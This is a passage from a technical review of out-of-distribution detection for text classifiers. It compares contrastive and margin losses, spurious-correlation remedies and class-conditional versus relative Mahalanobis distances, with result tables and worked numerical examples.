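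Zhou and colleagues argue that their margin loss fixes a problem with the supervised loss, which produces hardly any gradient once positives and negatives are far enough apart, even though OOD detection benefits from separating the classes as much as possible. This doesn't match the formulas, because the margin loss has no gradient beyond the margin, while the supervised loss still has a small one.

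The margin loss keeps pulling two texts of the same class together, however far away the other classes are. The gradient of this pull is proportional to the difference between the two embeddings, so it vanishes only when they are identical. The pull also acts in every direction in which the embeddings differ, whereas cross-entropy acts on the embedding only along the class vectors and largely leaves other variation within a class alone.

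This probably explains why the margin loss works so well with the Mahalanobis distance. The pull shrinks the spread of the training data in directions that the classifier doesn't use, and the Mahalanobis distance divides by that spread. An OOD text that still deviates in one of these directions then gets a very high score. This works only if the OOD texts contract less than the training texts, since contracting both equally leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged.

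### Texts from other tasks

Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large for ten epochs on each of four datasets and used texts from other tasks as OOD data. They estimated the class means and the covariance from ID validation texts and averaged the results over five random seeds. The table gives the mean FPR95 with the Mahalanobis distance. TREC-10 is a set of questions sorted by type of answer.

| Training texts | Cross-entropy alone | With supervised contrastive loss | With margin loss |
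|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 18.3% | 26.6% | 0.6% |
| IMDB | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| TREC-10 | 2.7% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 7.3% | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| Mean | 7.3% | 10.5% | 1.7% |

The supervised loss made detection worse on three of the four datasets. The margin loss improved it on all four, and classification accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. About 80% of the average improvement came from SST-2, though, and the largest change there was on newsgroup postings, where FPR95 fell from 39.5% to 0%. The postings differ from SST-2's one-sentence film reviews in length and format as well as in subject. When 20 Newsgroups was the training data, the margin loss improved detection on three of the seven OOD sets and slightly worsened it on the other four.

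Two further checks by Zhou and colleagues support the view that the persistent pull matters. When they replaced the squared distance in the margin loss with cosine distance, which the supervised loss also uses, the average FPR95 was still 3.0%. So the form of the loss matters much more than the choice of distance. When they used the classifier's confidence as the novelty score, the margin loss barely helped. FPR95 fell from 35.0% to 33.7%, but AUROC also fell, from 0.941 to 0.930.

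Uppaal and colleagues ran the same method, presumably with the margin loss, on their seven pairs with 20 Newsgroups as training data. With the Mahalanobis distance, it lowered the average FPR95 from 19.2% to 15.5%, although it raised the rate on three pairs. With the nearest-neighbour score, the average rose from 28.1% to 61.3%. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, that score does not divide by the spread of the training data, so it cannot use directions in which that data varies little. The margin loss may therefore not work with other distances.

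The near-perfect results also seem to depend on long training. Chen and colleagues repeated the SST-2 experiment with RoBERTa-base and a similar set of other tasks, and the margin loss lowered FPR95 only from 48.8% to 29.4%. On 20 Newsgroups it raised FPR95 from 15.8% to 18.5%. The smaller encoder is unlikely to explain the weaker results, because RoBERTa-base averaged 2.0% in the original study. Zhou and colleagues trained on 67,349 texts from SST-2 in that study, while Chen and colleagues trained on 6,920. Taking batch size and number of epochs into account, the original encoder had about ten times as many updates in which to compact its classes. The two studies also chose their OOD collections and final model versions differently, so longer training is a plausible explanation but not an established one.

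*Semantic Role Labeling Guided Out-of-distribution Detection* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reuses the margin loss with a longer embedding that includes separate averages for the words describing who acts, the action, and who or what is acted on. The aim is to ignore fillers and punctuation and to catch novel texts that resemble the training data in meaning. However, the paper uses the benchmark of Zhou and colleagues, in which the OOD texts come from other tasks, so its results cannot show whether this kind of embedding helps with a new class from a familiar source.

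### New classes from the same source

Zhou and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on new classes. They removed one randomly chosen class from TREC-10 or 20 Newsgroups, trained on the rest, and averaged the results over five trials. With the Mahalanobis distance, the margin loss raised AUROC only from 0.755 to 0.766 on TREC-10 and from 0.772 to 0.785 on 20 Newsgroups. FPR95 worsened on TREC-10, from 56.1% to 61.3%, and improved slightly on 20 Newsgroups, from 74.1% to 72.7%. They don't report the spread across trials, and with only five, the choice of held-out class could easily shift a result by more than a point. They describe novel classes as an unsolved challenge.

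The re-test by Chen and colleagues covers more datasets and separates the two kinds of shift. They used the same weight and temperature and changed only the training loss between columns. The table shows FPR95 with the Mahalanobis distance.

| Shift | Training texts | Cross-entropy alone | With supervised contrastive loss | With margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | NewsCategory | 58.16% | 67.00% | 59.31% |
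| Semantic | AGNews | 64.06% | 69.26% | 67.48% |
| Semantic | ROSTD | 1.06% | 3.42% | 11.07% |
| Semantic | CLINC150 | 12.26% | 12.90% | 12.40% |
| Semantic | Mean | 33.89% | 38.15% | 37.57% |
| Background | SST-2 | 91.28% | 88.05% | 32.61% |
| Background | IMDB | 47.78% | 63.11% | 4.70% |
| Background | Twitter | 88.49% | 84.53% | 72.51% |
| Background | Jigsaw | 96.25% | 94.57% | 96.90% |
| Background | Mean | 80.95% | 82.57% | 51.68% |

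Neither contrastive loss improved the detection of new classes on any of the four semantic-shift datasets. The margin loss did little harm on three of them. Most of the rise in its average miss rate comes from ROSTD, where the detector went from missing almost no unknown requests to missing one in nine. The supervised loss did the most harm on the two news datasets, which are the better test of whether a detector responds to meaning.

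The temperature may account for part of that damage. Uppaal and colleagues tried ten temperatures for the supervised loss on their own split of NewsCategory. FPR95 was lowest at a temperature of 0.1 (47.8%) and was 52.5% at 0.3, the value the other two studies used. Even at 0.1, the supervised loss only matched plain cross-entropy.

Their full comparison leads to the same conclusion. The main results of Uppaal and colleagues appear to contain a copying error, so only their epoch-by-epoch results can be used to compare the two losses on NewsCategory. After ten epochs, with the Mahalanobis distance, cross-entropy had an AUROC of 0.887 and an FPR95 of 47.9%, while supervised contrastive training had an AUROC of 0.877 and an FPR95 of 46.5%. With the nearest-neighbour score, the AUROCs were 0.924 for cross-entropy and 0.925 for supervised contrastive training. Differences this small in a single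 run are not evidence for either loss.

### How often does a text meet a partner?

Some of these null results are weak evidence because of the batch size. A contrastive loss can pull an anchor only towards a text of its own class in the same batch. With C equally common classes and random batches of B texts, the chance that an anchor has at least one such partner is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)^{B-1}$$

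Chen and colleagues used batches of 16. CLINC150 has 150 intents, so only about 10% of requests would have shared a batch with another request of the same intent. The rest contributed nothing to the supervised contrastive loss, so training was nearly the same as with cross-entropy alone. This may be why all three CLINC150 results are within a point of one another. The contrastive losses didn't help on the news collections either, although these have only four or five classes and at least 96% of articles would have shared a batch with another article of the same class.

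Uppaal and colleagues used batches of only four texts. With the 20 classes of 20 Newsgroups, about 14% of postings would have shared a batch with another posting from their class. After ten epochs, the class centres were 92 degrees apart under both losses, and a typical posting was about 14 degrees from its class centre with cross-entropy and 16 with the added contrastive loss. The supervised contrastive loss did not make the classes more compact, so this experiment provides little evidence about the effect of more compact classes. Their news split also has many classes and probably has the same problem.

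### Does the loss make the score respond to meaning?

In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the margin loss slightly reduced the detection of new classes and greatly increased the rejection of known classes from other sources. A loss that redirected the novelty score towards meaning would instead make the detector reject more new classes and accept more texts of known classes in an unfamiliar style. Training on labels had made the detector less sensitive to surface form, and the margin loss restored part of that sensitivity.

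Differences in text length may explain much of the restored part. The two film-review pairs account for about 87% of the total reduction in FPR95 under background shift, and the texts in each pair differ in average length by a factor of 12. The gain was 16 points on tweets and zero on Wikipedia comments. Whether the gain is desirable depends on the application. Zhou and colleagues excluded the SST-2 and IMDB pair from their tests because both datasets have the same classes, positive and negative reviews, and they say a model can accept known classes from another corpus. By their definition, a detector trained on SST-2 raises a false alarm when it rejects an IMDB review.

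The pull also shrinks differences between texts of the same class, whether or not those differences would help identify a class missing from the training data. Suppose the newspaper's training set contains a politics article about a vaccine law and another about an election. Scientific vocabulary is one of the main differences between them, and the loss penalizes any difference between their embeddings. Training can therefore remove the feature that would have marked a science article as new. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would explain why compact classes do not help with new topics in the way their inventors hoped.

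Compactness alone doesn't guarantee better detection of other sources. The IMDB experiment of Uppaal and colleagues avoids the batch problem, since with two classes nearly 90% of reviews share a batch of four with another review of the same class. The supervised contrastive loss produced much tighter classes, with a typical review 4 degrees from its class centre, compared with 14 for cross-entropy, and the two centres 168 degrees apart instead of 130. Yet FPR95 on SST-2 reviews rose from 61.8% to 80.0%, and none of the ten temperatures they tried brought it below 75%. Chen and colleagues also saw FPR95 rise on this pair with the supervised loss, from 47.78% to 63.11%, while the margin loss lowered it to 4.70%.

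So tight classes help only if the novel texts stay outside them. With the supervised loss, the encoder seems to have drawn the short reviews into the same two clusters as the long ones. The margin loss left the short reviews outside. This may be because it also constrains the length of the embedding vector, which the supervised loss discards, or because its pull keeps acting in directions unrelated to sentiment. Neither study tested these explanations.

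### The evidence from intent detection

Studies of dialogue assistants have reported more favourable results. In *Modeling Discriminative Representations for Out-of-Domain Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder with the supervised contrastive loss for up to 100 epochs and then with cross-entropy for ten more. They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older network that reads text word by word, on requests from CLINC150. Their main detector uses the Mahalanobis distance to each class, and every result is an average over five runs.

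They report the F1 score for unknown requests, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged requests that are unknown) and recall (the share of unknown requests that the detector flags). Higher is better. Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the threshold.

| Encoder | Training requests per intent | Cross-entropy alone | Contrastive loss first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 100 | 66.17 | 68.03 |
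| BERT | 50 | 62.58 | 64.52 |
| LSTM | 100 | 65.23 | 67.68 |
| LSTM | 50 | 61.07 | 64.44 |
| LSTM | 10 | 42.16 | 50.10 |

The gain is consistent, and for the LSTM it grows as training data becomes scarce. It also appears with other detectors. With classifier confidence as the score, the LSTM's F1 rose from 34.91 to 39.34. For BERT with the full training set, the practical gain is small. Recall rose from 64.24% to 66.84%, so BERT caught about 26 more of the 1,000 unknown requests in the test set. BERT's average variance within an intent still fell by about a fifth, and LSTM intents that lay close together moved further apart.

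Some of the gain comes from altered copies of the training requests, which Zeng and colleagues used as additional positives. They made each copy by adding the small change to the request's word vectors that most increases the classifier's error. Without the copies, contrastive training still beat cross-entropy, but by less. The contrastive models also went through a long training stage that the plain cross-entropy models skipped, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

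The copies probably matter because of the batch size. Zeng and colleagues used batches of 50, in which only about 28% of requests would have a partner from the same intent. With a copy, every request has at least one positive. Consistent with this, a batch size of 200, which gives about 74% of requests a real partner, raised the LSTM's F1 from 67.68 to 68.63. Wang and Mine (2024), in *One Stone, Four Birds*, give the same reason for a simpler method. They run each request through the encoder twice with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, so the two embeddings differ slightly. They report that in their earlier experiments this improved detection more than using no copies or making copies in more complex ways.

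The order of training also matters. Training the LSTM on cross-entropy first and the contrastive loss second lowered F1 from 65.23 to 63.40 and accuracy on known intents from 86.34% to 82.29%. Training on both losses at once gave an F1 of 67.25, close to the 67.68 from training on the contrastive loss first. Zhou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also trained on both losses at once, so the order of the stages does not explain why the supervised loss failed for them. The task, the lack of copies and the amount of data per class are more likely reasons.

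Wang and Mine argue for replacing cross-entropy altogether because, they say, it leaves different intents mixed together with unclear boundaries. Uppaal and colleagues' measurements don't support this as a general claim, since ten epochs of cross-entropy separated the classes well on both topic collections. The claim may apply better to data with 150 intents, where neighbouring classes are close in meaning and each has few training examples.

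### Recent work with newer encoders

Researchers have continued to train intent detectors with contrastive losses. *DROID* (2025) lists several, including KNNCL, which uses nearest neighbours to choose which texts to pull together, and TCAB, which learns clusters and their boundaries jointly. *DROID* instead combines two different encoders with a simple decision rule.

Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*, go further by not training the detector's encoder. They embed each request with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small sentence-embedding model with 22 million parameters, and split each known intent into two clusters. They compute a centre for each cluster, and a radius based on how far the cluster's training requests lie from that centre. The detector flags a request that falls outside every radius. The next table shows F1 for unknown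 texts when half of the classes are known. StackOverflow is a set of short technical texts, Banking77 contains banking requests, and DA-ADB is a trained detector that learns a boundary around each class.

| Dataset | KNNCL | DA-ADB | Untrained MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 87.85 | 90.10 | 91.96 |
| StackOverflow | 8.50 | 88.86 | 89.71 |
| Banking77 | 67.21 | 79.93 | 88.23 |

The MiniLM detector also had the highest F1 for unknown texts when a quarter or three quarters of the classes were known. Good detection on these datasets evidently did not require contrastive training on the intent labels.

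The comparison with KNNCL is less fair than it looks in the table, because Xu and colleagues used some unknown requests to choose the width of their boundaries, which helps a score that depends on the threshold. KNNCL's result on StackOverflow looks like a threshold failure. A detector that flagged every text would score about 67, so KNNCL must have flagged very few. Its embeddings may still have contained useful information about the unknown classes, which AUROC would have shown. The MiniLM system was also worse at naming the known intents, with an average F1 of 79.95 on CLINC150 compared with 83.25 for KNNCL, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the separate models that do the naming.

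No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared cross-entropy with either contrastive loss on a current large embedding model with everything else fixed. The MiniLM result isn't evidence against contrastive learning in general, because all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was itself trained with a contrastive objective on a very large number of sentence pairs. The positive pairs in that training were sentences that belong together, such as a question and its answer, whereas the losses above treat any two texts with the same class label as a positive pair.

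## How does the choice of training pairs decide which differences count?

A contrastive loss trains an encoder to respond less to whatever varies within positive pairs and to preserve whatever separates negative pairs, whether or not those differences affect meaning. The choice of pairs therefore decides what the embeddings ignore. If a developer pairs texts from a single newspaper by class label alone, no pair contains a change of source, so the loss never penalizes the encoder for responding to one.

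Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this for training without labels, where a positive pair is an input and an altered copy, in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They call whatever the alteration never changes "content" and whatever it can change "style". Under their assumptions and with unlimited data, an encoder that matches the pairs while spreading its outputs as evenly as possible encodes all of the content and nothing else.

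They also ran simulations with five content and five style variables. The embeddings explained at least 98% of the variation in content in every setting. They explained only 7% of the variation in style in the simplest setting, but 80% when style depended partly on content. This is consistent with the proof, because an embedding that holds only content still predicts style when style depends on content.

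When training pairs share an easily learned property, an encoder can learn that property instead of the one that matters. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained an image encoder on pairs of small crops from the same picture. Both crops usually show the same background colour, and the embeddings predicted that colour perfectly but predicted the object only 14% of the time, which is chance for seven kinds of object. When the researchers also changed the colours at random, the embeddings predicted the object every time and carried almost no information about the background colour. Two passages from one news article pose a similar risk, since they share a publisher and a format as well as a topic.

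### A worked example with four texts

Suppose a newspaper article and a blog post are about politics, and another article and post are about sport. A difference in topic adds a² to the squared distance between two embeddings, and a difference in style adds b². Before training, a² is 1 and b² is 4, since pre-trained encoders tend to separate sources more than classes. The loss is a simplified margin-based loss with the margin fixed at 4.

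Suppose the developer pairs texts on the same topic in different styles. The negatives are texts on different topics in the same style. The politics article and the politics post are 4 apart, entirely because of style, so the pull shrinks b. The politics article and the sport article are 1 apart, entirely because of topic, so the push of 4 − 1 = 3 enlarges a. The loss reaches zero when b² is 0 and a² is 4. The politics post then has the same embedding as the politics article.

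Now suppose the developer trains only on newspaper articles. Positive pairs share a topic and negative pairs don't, but no pair differs in style, so b appears nowhere in the loss. Training can raise a² to 4 and leave b² at 4. The politics post is then as far from the politics article as the sport article is, and a detector may flag it. (In a real encoder b can still change, because the same weights represent topic and style.)

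### When labels and style coincide

Suppose a company trains a classifier on customer messages, and every complaint is an email while every question is a chat message. Each negative pair then differs in both meaning and style, so its squared distance is 1 + 4 = 5. That is beyond the margin, so the loss is zero and the encoder learns nothing about meaning. A larger margin doesn't solve the problem, because the derivatives of the push term with respect to a and b are −2a and −2b. Gradient descent therefore enlarges both in proportion, and style remains the larger difference.

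An emailed request to cancel an account would then lie close to the complaints, so the detector would probably miss it. A complaint typed into the chat would lie closer to the questions than to the other complaints.

Real correlations are usually weaker than this, but class-based pairs still contain little information about which difference matters. If 95% of complaints are emails and 95% of questions are chat messages, only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of random positive pairs differ in style. The same percentage of random negative pairs share a style.

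Text datasets contain such correlations too. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) give the example of a sentiment classifier that associates "performances" with positive film reviews. They found that such correlations make unrelated words cluster in the embedding space.

*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) deliberately samples the rare informative pairs. Its positive pairs share a class but differ in the misleading attribute, and its negative pairs share the attribute but differ in class. Since the attribute labels are often missing, the method first trains an ordinary classifier. This classifier tends to rely on the attribute, so its predictions can replace the missing labels.

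They tested this on Waterbirds, a set of images in which 95% of the birds appear against the background typical of their type (water for waterbirds, land for landbirds). With ordinary class-based pairs, accuracy was 62.3% on the worst combination of bird and background. The selected pairs raised this to 88.5%, and the embeddings carried almost no information about the background. Average accuracy fell from 96.8% to 90.9%, because the background had been a useful clue for most images.

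Pair selection worked less well on text. The task was to recognize toxic online comments whether or not they mentioned a demographic group. Compared with ordinary training, pair selection raised worst-group accuracy from 58.6% to 68.9% but lowered average accuracy from 92.1% to 81.7%. A simpler method, which gives extra weight to training examples that a first classifier gets wrong, reached 69.3% worst-group accuracy and 91.1% average accuracy. None of these experiments measured novelty detection.

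Later methods differ in how they find or weight the pairs. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) clusters the embeddings and forms positive pairs from examples in the same class but different clusters. *SpurCon* (2026), a method for medical images, gives the most weight to positive pairs that differ only in the misleading cue.

### What the correlation does to novelty detection

The direct evidence on novelty detection comes from images. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained classifiers on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of birds on their typical background. They computed novelty scores from the classifiers' outputs and tested them on two kinds of OOD image: water and land scenes without birds, and images from three unrelated datasets. The table shows FPR95, with the results for the three unrelated datasets averaged.

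| Birds on their typical background | Scenes without birds | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correlation) | 59.89% | 19.20% |
| 70% | 74.22% | 37.35% |
| 90% | 74.39% | 51.32% |

On average, the classifiers labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds, so they were relying on the background. The rise in the middle column is only suggestive, because each figure is an average of four runs with a standard deviation of about 12 points. The rise for unrelated images is much larger.

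The correlation can't be the only problem, because the detector missed 60% of the empty scenes even without it. The problem is clearer with the Mahalanobis distance, which accepted just 0.80% of unrelated images but 69.35% of the empty scenes when 70% of birds were on their typical background. Text detectors show the same pattern when they flag an unfamiliar source but miss a new class from a familiar source.

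Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain the two failures separately. A confidence score fails when the classifier uses the background to choose a label, and this gets worse as the correlation between background and label grows. A distance-based score can fail whenever the embedding contains any information about the background. A new object on a familiar background then matches the training data in many directions and differs in only a few, so small errors in the estimated distribution can hide the difference. In their measurements, the Mahalanobis distance performed poorly on familiar backgrounds at every strength of correlation, which fits this account.

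### Nuisance-randomized training

A nuisance is a property, such as background or style, that shouldn't affect the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, remove its correlation with the label by reweighting the training data. Each example with label y and nuisance z gets the weight

$$w = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z)}$$

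Suppose the company has 500 complaints, of which 450 are emails, and 500 questions, of which 450 are chat messages. Complaints make up half of all messages, but 90% of emails and 10% of chat messages. Each emailed complaint therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and each chat complaint gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The 450 emailed complaints now count as 250 messages, and so do the 50 chat complaints. The same happens with the questions, so the format no longer helps to predict the label.

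Reweighting alone doesn't remove style from the embedding. Some features also depend on both the label and the style. Exclamation marks, for instance, might be common both in complaints and in chat messages, so a classifier could use their number to identify complaints more accurately if it were also given the format. Puli and colleagues therefore add the constraint that, given the embedding, the nuisance should provide no further information about the label.

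Zhang and Ranganath adapted this approach to novelty detection. For confidence scores they only reweight. For distances they also add a penalty on the mutual information I, which measures how much the embedding r and the label together reveal about the nuisance:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, I(z;\, r, y)$$

They compute both terms on the reweighted data. In the original data, an encoder could not remove everything that predicts "email" without also removing much of what identifies a complaint.

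On Waterbirds with 70% of birds on their typical background, reweighting raised AUROC for detecting scenes without birds from 0.821 to 0.869, with a standard error of about 0.016 for each figure. The five existing domain generalization methods that Ming and colleagues had tested reached 0.811 to 0.829. The full method generally improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance too, but not on coloured digits, and the results on celebrity photographs with a 90% correlation varied too much to be conclusive. The embeddings still contained some information about the nuisance. Detection of images with unfamiliar backgrounds mostly stayed the same or improved, so in these tests, getting better at detecting differences in meaning did not make detection of more distant inputs worse.

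This is the best evidence that breaking the correlation helps a detector respond to meaning, but it all comes from images with one known nuisance. The problem persists in newer work. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead corrects the class centres after training, and two variants of its method had an FPR95 of about 6% on Waterbirds but 94% on celebrity photographs.

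The developer also has to know what the nuisance is. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) proves that this kind of robustness always requires some knowledge beyond the training data. It proposes corrupting the meaning of each input and using whatever still predicts the label as a stand-in for the nuisance. A text's source, format and length are often recorded, which should make reweighting easier. But if every complaint is an email, there are no chat complaints to give more weight to, so someone has to collect or write them.

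### Writing the missing pairs

*BARLE* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) generates text pairs automatically, though for the opposite purpose, which is to make a detector notice background shift. A masked language model replaces some words in each training text with likely alternatives. For example, "a sane and breathtakingly creative film" becomes "a massive and perfectly executed painting", which keeps the positive sentiment but changes the subject.

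They then apply the margin-based contrastive loss in two versions. One uses ordinary class-based pairs. The other treats any two original texts as a positive pair and an original and an altered text as a negative pair, which preserves whatever distinguishes the original texts from their altered copies.

One test used RoBERTa-large and the Mahalanobis distance, with Yahoo questions and answers as training texts and news on the same five topics as OOD texts. FPR95 fell from 43.6% with cross-entropy alone to 21.8%. With Amazon product reviews as training texts and IMDB film reviews as OOD texts, it fell from 96.4% to 65.0%.

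An ablation on the Yahoo data better isolates the effect of the choice of pairs. Averaged over four novelty scores, AUROC was 0.780 with cross-entropy alone. Adding a contrastive loss raised it to 0.792 with class-based pairs and to 0.843 with pairs made from original and altered texts. The altered texts are extra training data, which may account for some of the difference, but the choice of pairs evidently mattered more than the use of a contrastive loss.

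Reversing these roles should make the encoder less sensitive to style, because the loss would pull an original and its restyled copy together as a positive pair. This is an inference, since Duan and colleagues tested neither reversed pairs nor the detection of new classes. Their copies would also be unsuitable for a topic classifier, because a positive pair that turns a film into a painting would teach the encoder to ignore a difference the classifier needs.

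Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Semantic OOD Detection in Unseen Domains*, tested something close to the reversed design on images. Their system generates a copy of each image with the same content in a new visual style and penalizes the distance between the two embeddings. They report that it detects new classes in unfamiliar styles better than combinations of earlier methods. But the system also trains on artificial OOD images, made by blending the content of two classes, so the result doesn't show how much the pairs contributed.

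No study seems to have trained a text novelty detector on paraphrases or style transfers as positive pairs, whether people or language models wrote them. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) covers the opposite case, texts with a familiar form but a different meaning. It deletes keywords from training requests, or replaces them with random strings, and labels the results as out of scope. The altered requests keep most of their wording, but a detector could learn to spot the random strings instead of the change in meaning.

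### How well can controlled pairs isolate one property?

The clearest demonstration with text isolates style instead of meaning. In *StyleDistance*, Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 100 pairs of near-exact paraphrases for each of 40 style features, such as formality, contractions or the active voice. One sentence in each pair shows the feature, and the other shows less of it or none. Human annotators agreed with these labels 92% of the time.

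Each training example has an anchor text, a positive and a negative. The anchor and positive share the style feature but differ in content, while the negative lacks the feature. In half of the examples, the negative is a paraphrase of the anchor, so the encoder can't use content to identify the positive. The loss is zero once the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by a set margin.

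The test measures how often an encoder matches a sentence to one with the same style and different content rather than one with the same content and a different style. Before training on the synthetic examples, RoBERTa-base did this 5% of the time. Training raised the rate to 31%, compared with 22% for an earlier model that used authorship and discussion topic as rough stand-ins for style and content. On formality, the rate rose from 9% to 73%.

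So controlled pairs can redirect an encoder, but they don't isolate style completely, since content still decided most of the comparisons. The low starting point is compatible with the finding that surface form dominates novelty scores, because the paraphrases in this test share most of their content, whereas a new article from a familiar newspaper may share little with any training article except its source.

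To train for meaning, a developer could swap the roles, using a paraphrase in another style as the positive and a text in the same style with another meaning as the negative. The pairs would have to cover the kinds of surface form that will appear in the detector's input. When Patel and colleagues left the tested features out of training, the average rate fell from 31% to 22%, and the rate for contractions fell from 22% to zero. Near-exact paraphrases also tend to have similar lengths, so they would do little to make a detector less sensitive to length.

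*Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) also aims to capture style. It trains a language model to reconstruct a human text from its machine paraphrase, using a style encoder that has to supply what the paraphrase changed. The paper uses style to recognize machine-written text, so it does not test the reversed design for novelty detection.

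## Does distance to each class work better than distance to the whole training set?

A developer can also change how the detector measures distance, without changing the encoder as fine-tuning and contrastive losses do. The class-conditional distance is the distance from a text to the nearest class mean, and the class-agnostic distance is the distance to the mean of all the training data. The relative distance is the class-conditional distance minus the class-agnostic distance.

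Distance to each class has a clear advantage over distance to the whole training set when the known classes form separate clusters and a new class falls between them. On fine-tuned text embeddings, though, the two have performed about equally well. The relative distance helped a lot on one text benchmark with a pre-trained encoder, but its formula cancels most of the evidence that a text comes from an unfamiliar domain.

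### The three formulas

Let z be the embedding of the new text, μ_c the mean of class c, and μ_0 the mean of all the training embeddings. The class-conditional distance, squared, is

$$d_{\text{class}}^2 = \min_c\ (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_W^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

The class-agnostic distance, squared, is

$$d_{\text{all}}^2 = (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_T^{-1} (z-\mu_0)$$

The relative distance is

$$r = d_{\text{class}}^2 - d_{\text{all}}^2$$

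The two covariance matrices measure different kinds of spread. The within-class covariance Σ_W measures how far training texts lie from their own class mean, pooled over all classes. The total covariance Σ_T measures how far they lie from the overall mean. A text's deviation from the overall mean is its deviation from its class mean plus that class mean's own deviation. The deviations within a class average to zero, so the cross terms vanish and

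$$\Sigma_T = \Sigma_W + \Sigma_B$$

$$\Sigma_B = \sum_c \frac{N_c}{N} (\mu_c-\mu_0)(\mu_c-\mu_0)^\top$$

Here N_c is the number of training texts in class c and N is the total number. The total covariance is therefore larger than the within-class covariance only in directions where the class means differ.

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) introduced the relative distance. Up to a constant, it is a log-likelihood ratio that compares how well the embedding fits the nearest class's Gaussian with how well it fits a single "background" Gaussian estimated from all the training data.

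### A worked example with two axes

Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions, the first for meaning and the second for style. Two equally common classes have means at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and each has a variance of 1 on both axes. Each class mean is 3 units from the overall mean, which adds 9 to the variance on the meaning axis, so the total variance is 10 for meaning and 1 for style.

A new class at (0, 0) lies 3 units from each class mean, so its squared class-conditional distance is 9/1 = 9. Its squared class-agnostic distance is 0 because it is at the overall mean. A text from a known class in a new style, at (3, 4), has a squared class-conditional distance of 4² = 16 and a squared class-agnostic distance of 9/10 + 16/1 = 16.9. The table also includes a far-domain text and a typical known text. The last row gives the thresholds that would accept 95% of ID texts if each class were Gaussian.

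| Text | Position | Class-conditional | Class-agnostic | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical known text | (3, 0) | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| New class | (0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Known class, new style | (3, 4) | 16 | 16.9 | −0.9 |
| Far-domain text | (3, 10) | 100 | 100.9 | −0.9 |
| Threshold | | about 6.0 | about 5.0 | about 2.8 |

The class-agnostic detector misses the new class but flags the other two unfamiliar texts. The class-conditional detector flags all three. The relative detector flags only the new class, which is ideal if the system can handle known classes in any style. But however far the far-domain text lies along the style axis, the relative detector gives it exactly the same score as a typical known text.

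### Why style cancels out of the relative distance

The cancellation is a general property of the formula. Measure every embedding from the overall mean and rescale the space so that the within-class covariance becomes the identity matrix I. Split the rescaled embedding into two perpendicular parts: u, which lies in the directions along which the class means differ, and v, which holds everything else. Write m_c for the rescaled class means and B for the rescaled covariance between them. Then

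$$d_{\text{class}}^2 = \min_c \lVert u-m_c \rVert^2 + \lVert v \rVert^2$$

$$d_{\text{all}}^2 = u^\top (I+B)^{-1} u + \lVert v \rVert^2$$

$$r = \min_c \lVert u-m_c \rVert^2 - u^\top (I+B)^{-1} u$$

The class means do not differ along v, so both distances scale v in the same way and the subtraction removes it. This holds even if the real classes have different spreads, as long as the detector uses one pooled matrix for all classes and estimates it from the same texts as the matrix for the whole training set.

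The means of K classes differ along at most K − 1 directions. RoBERTa-base embeddings have 768 dimensions, but the relative distance depends on at most 3 directions with four news classes and at most 149 with CLINC150's 150 intents.

Some of the discarded directions may carry new meaning. Suppose the example had a third axis for scientific content, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both classes. A science article at (3, 0, 5) has a class-conditional distance of 25, a class-agnostic distance of 25.9 and a relative distance of −0.9. The relative detector misses it because politics and sport do not differ on the scientific axis. It caught the new class at (0, 0) only because that class lay between the known ones on an axis that already separated them.

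Style does not always cancel out, either. If every complaint is an email and every question is a chat message, the class means differ in format as well as meaning, so format still affects the score. The relative distance removes whatever does not separate the known classes, so it doesn't require identifying style directions, as a method that removes chosen directions does.

A far-domain text can also be unusual along the class directions. A film review from a blog says little about politics or sport, so it might lie at (0, 10) instead of (3, 10). Its relative distance is then 109 − 100 = 9, and the detector flags it because of its position on the meaning axis. How much worse relative distance performs on far-domain text therefore depends on whether the encoder places that text near a known class or between classes. Ren and colleagues did not test this.

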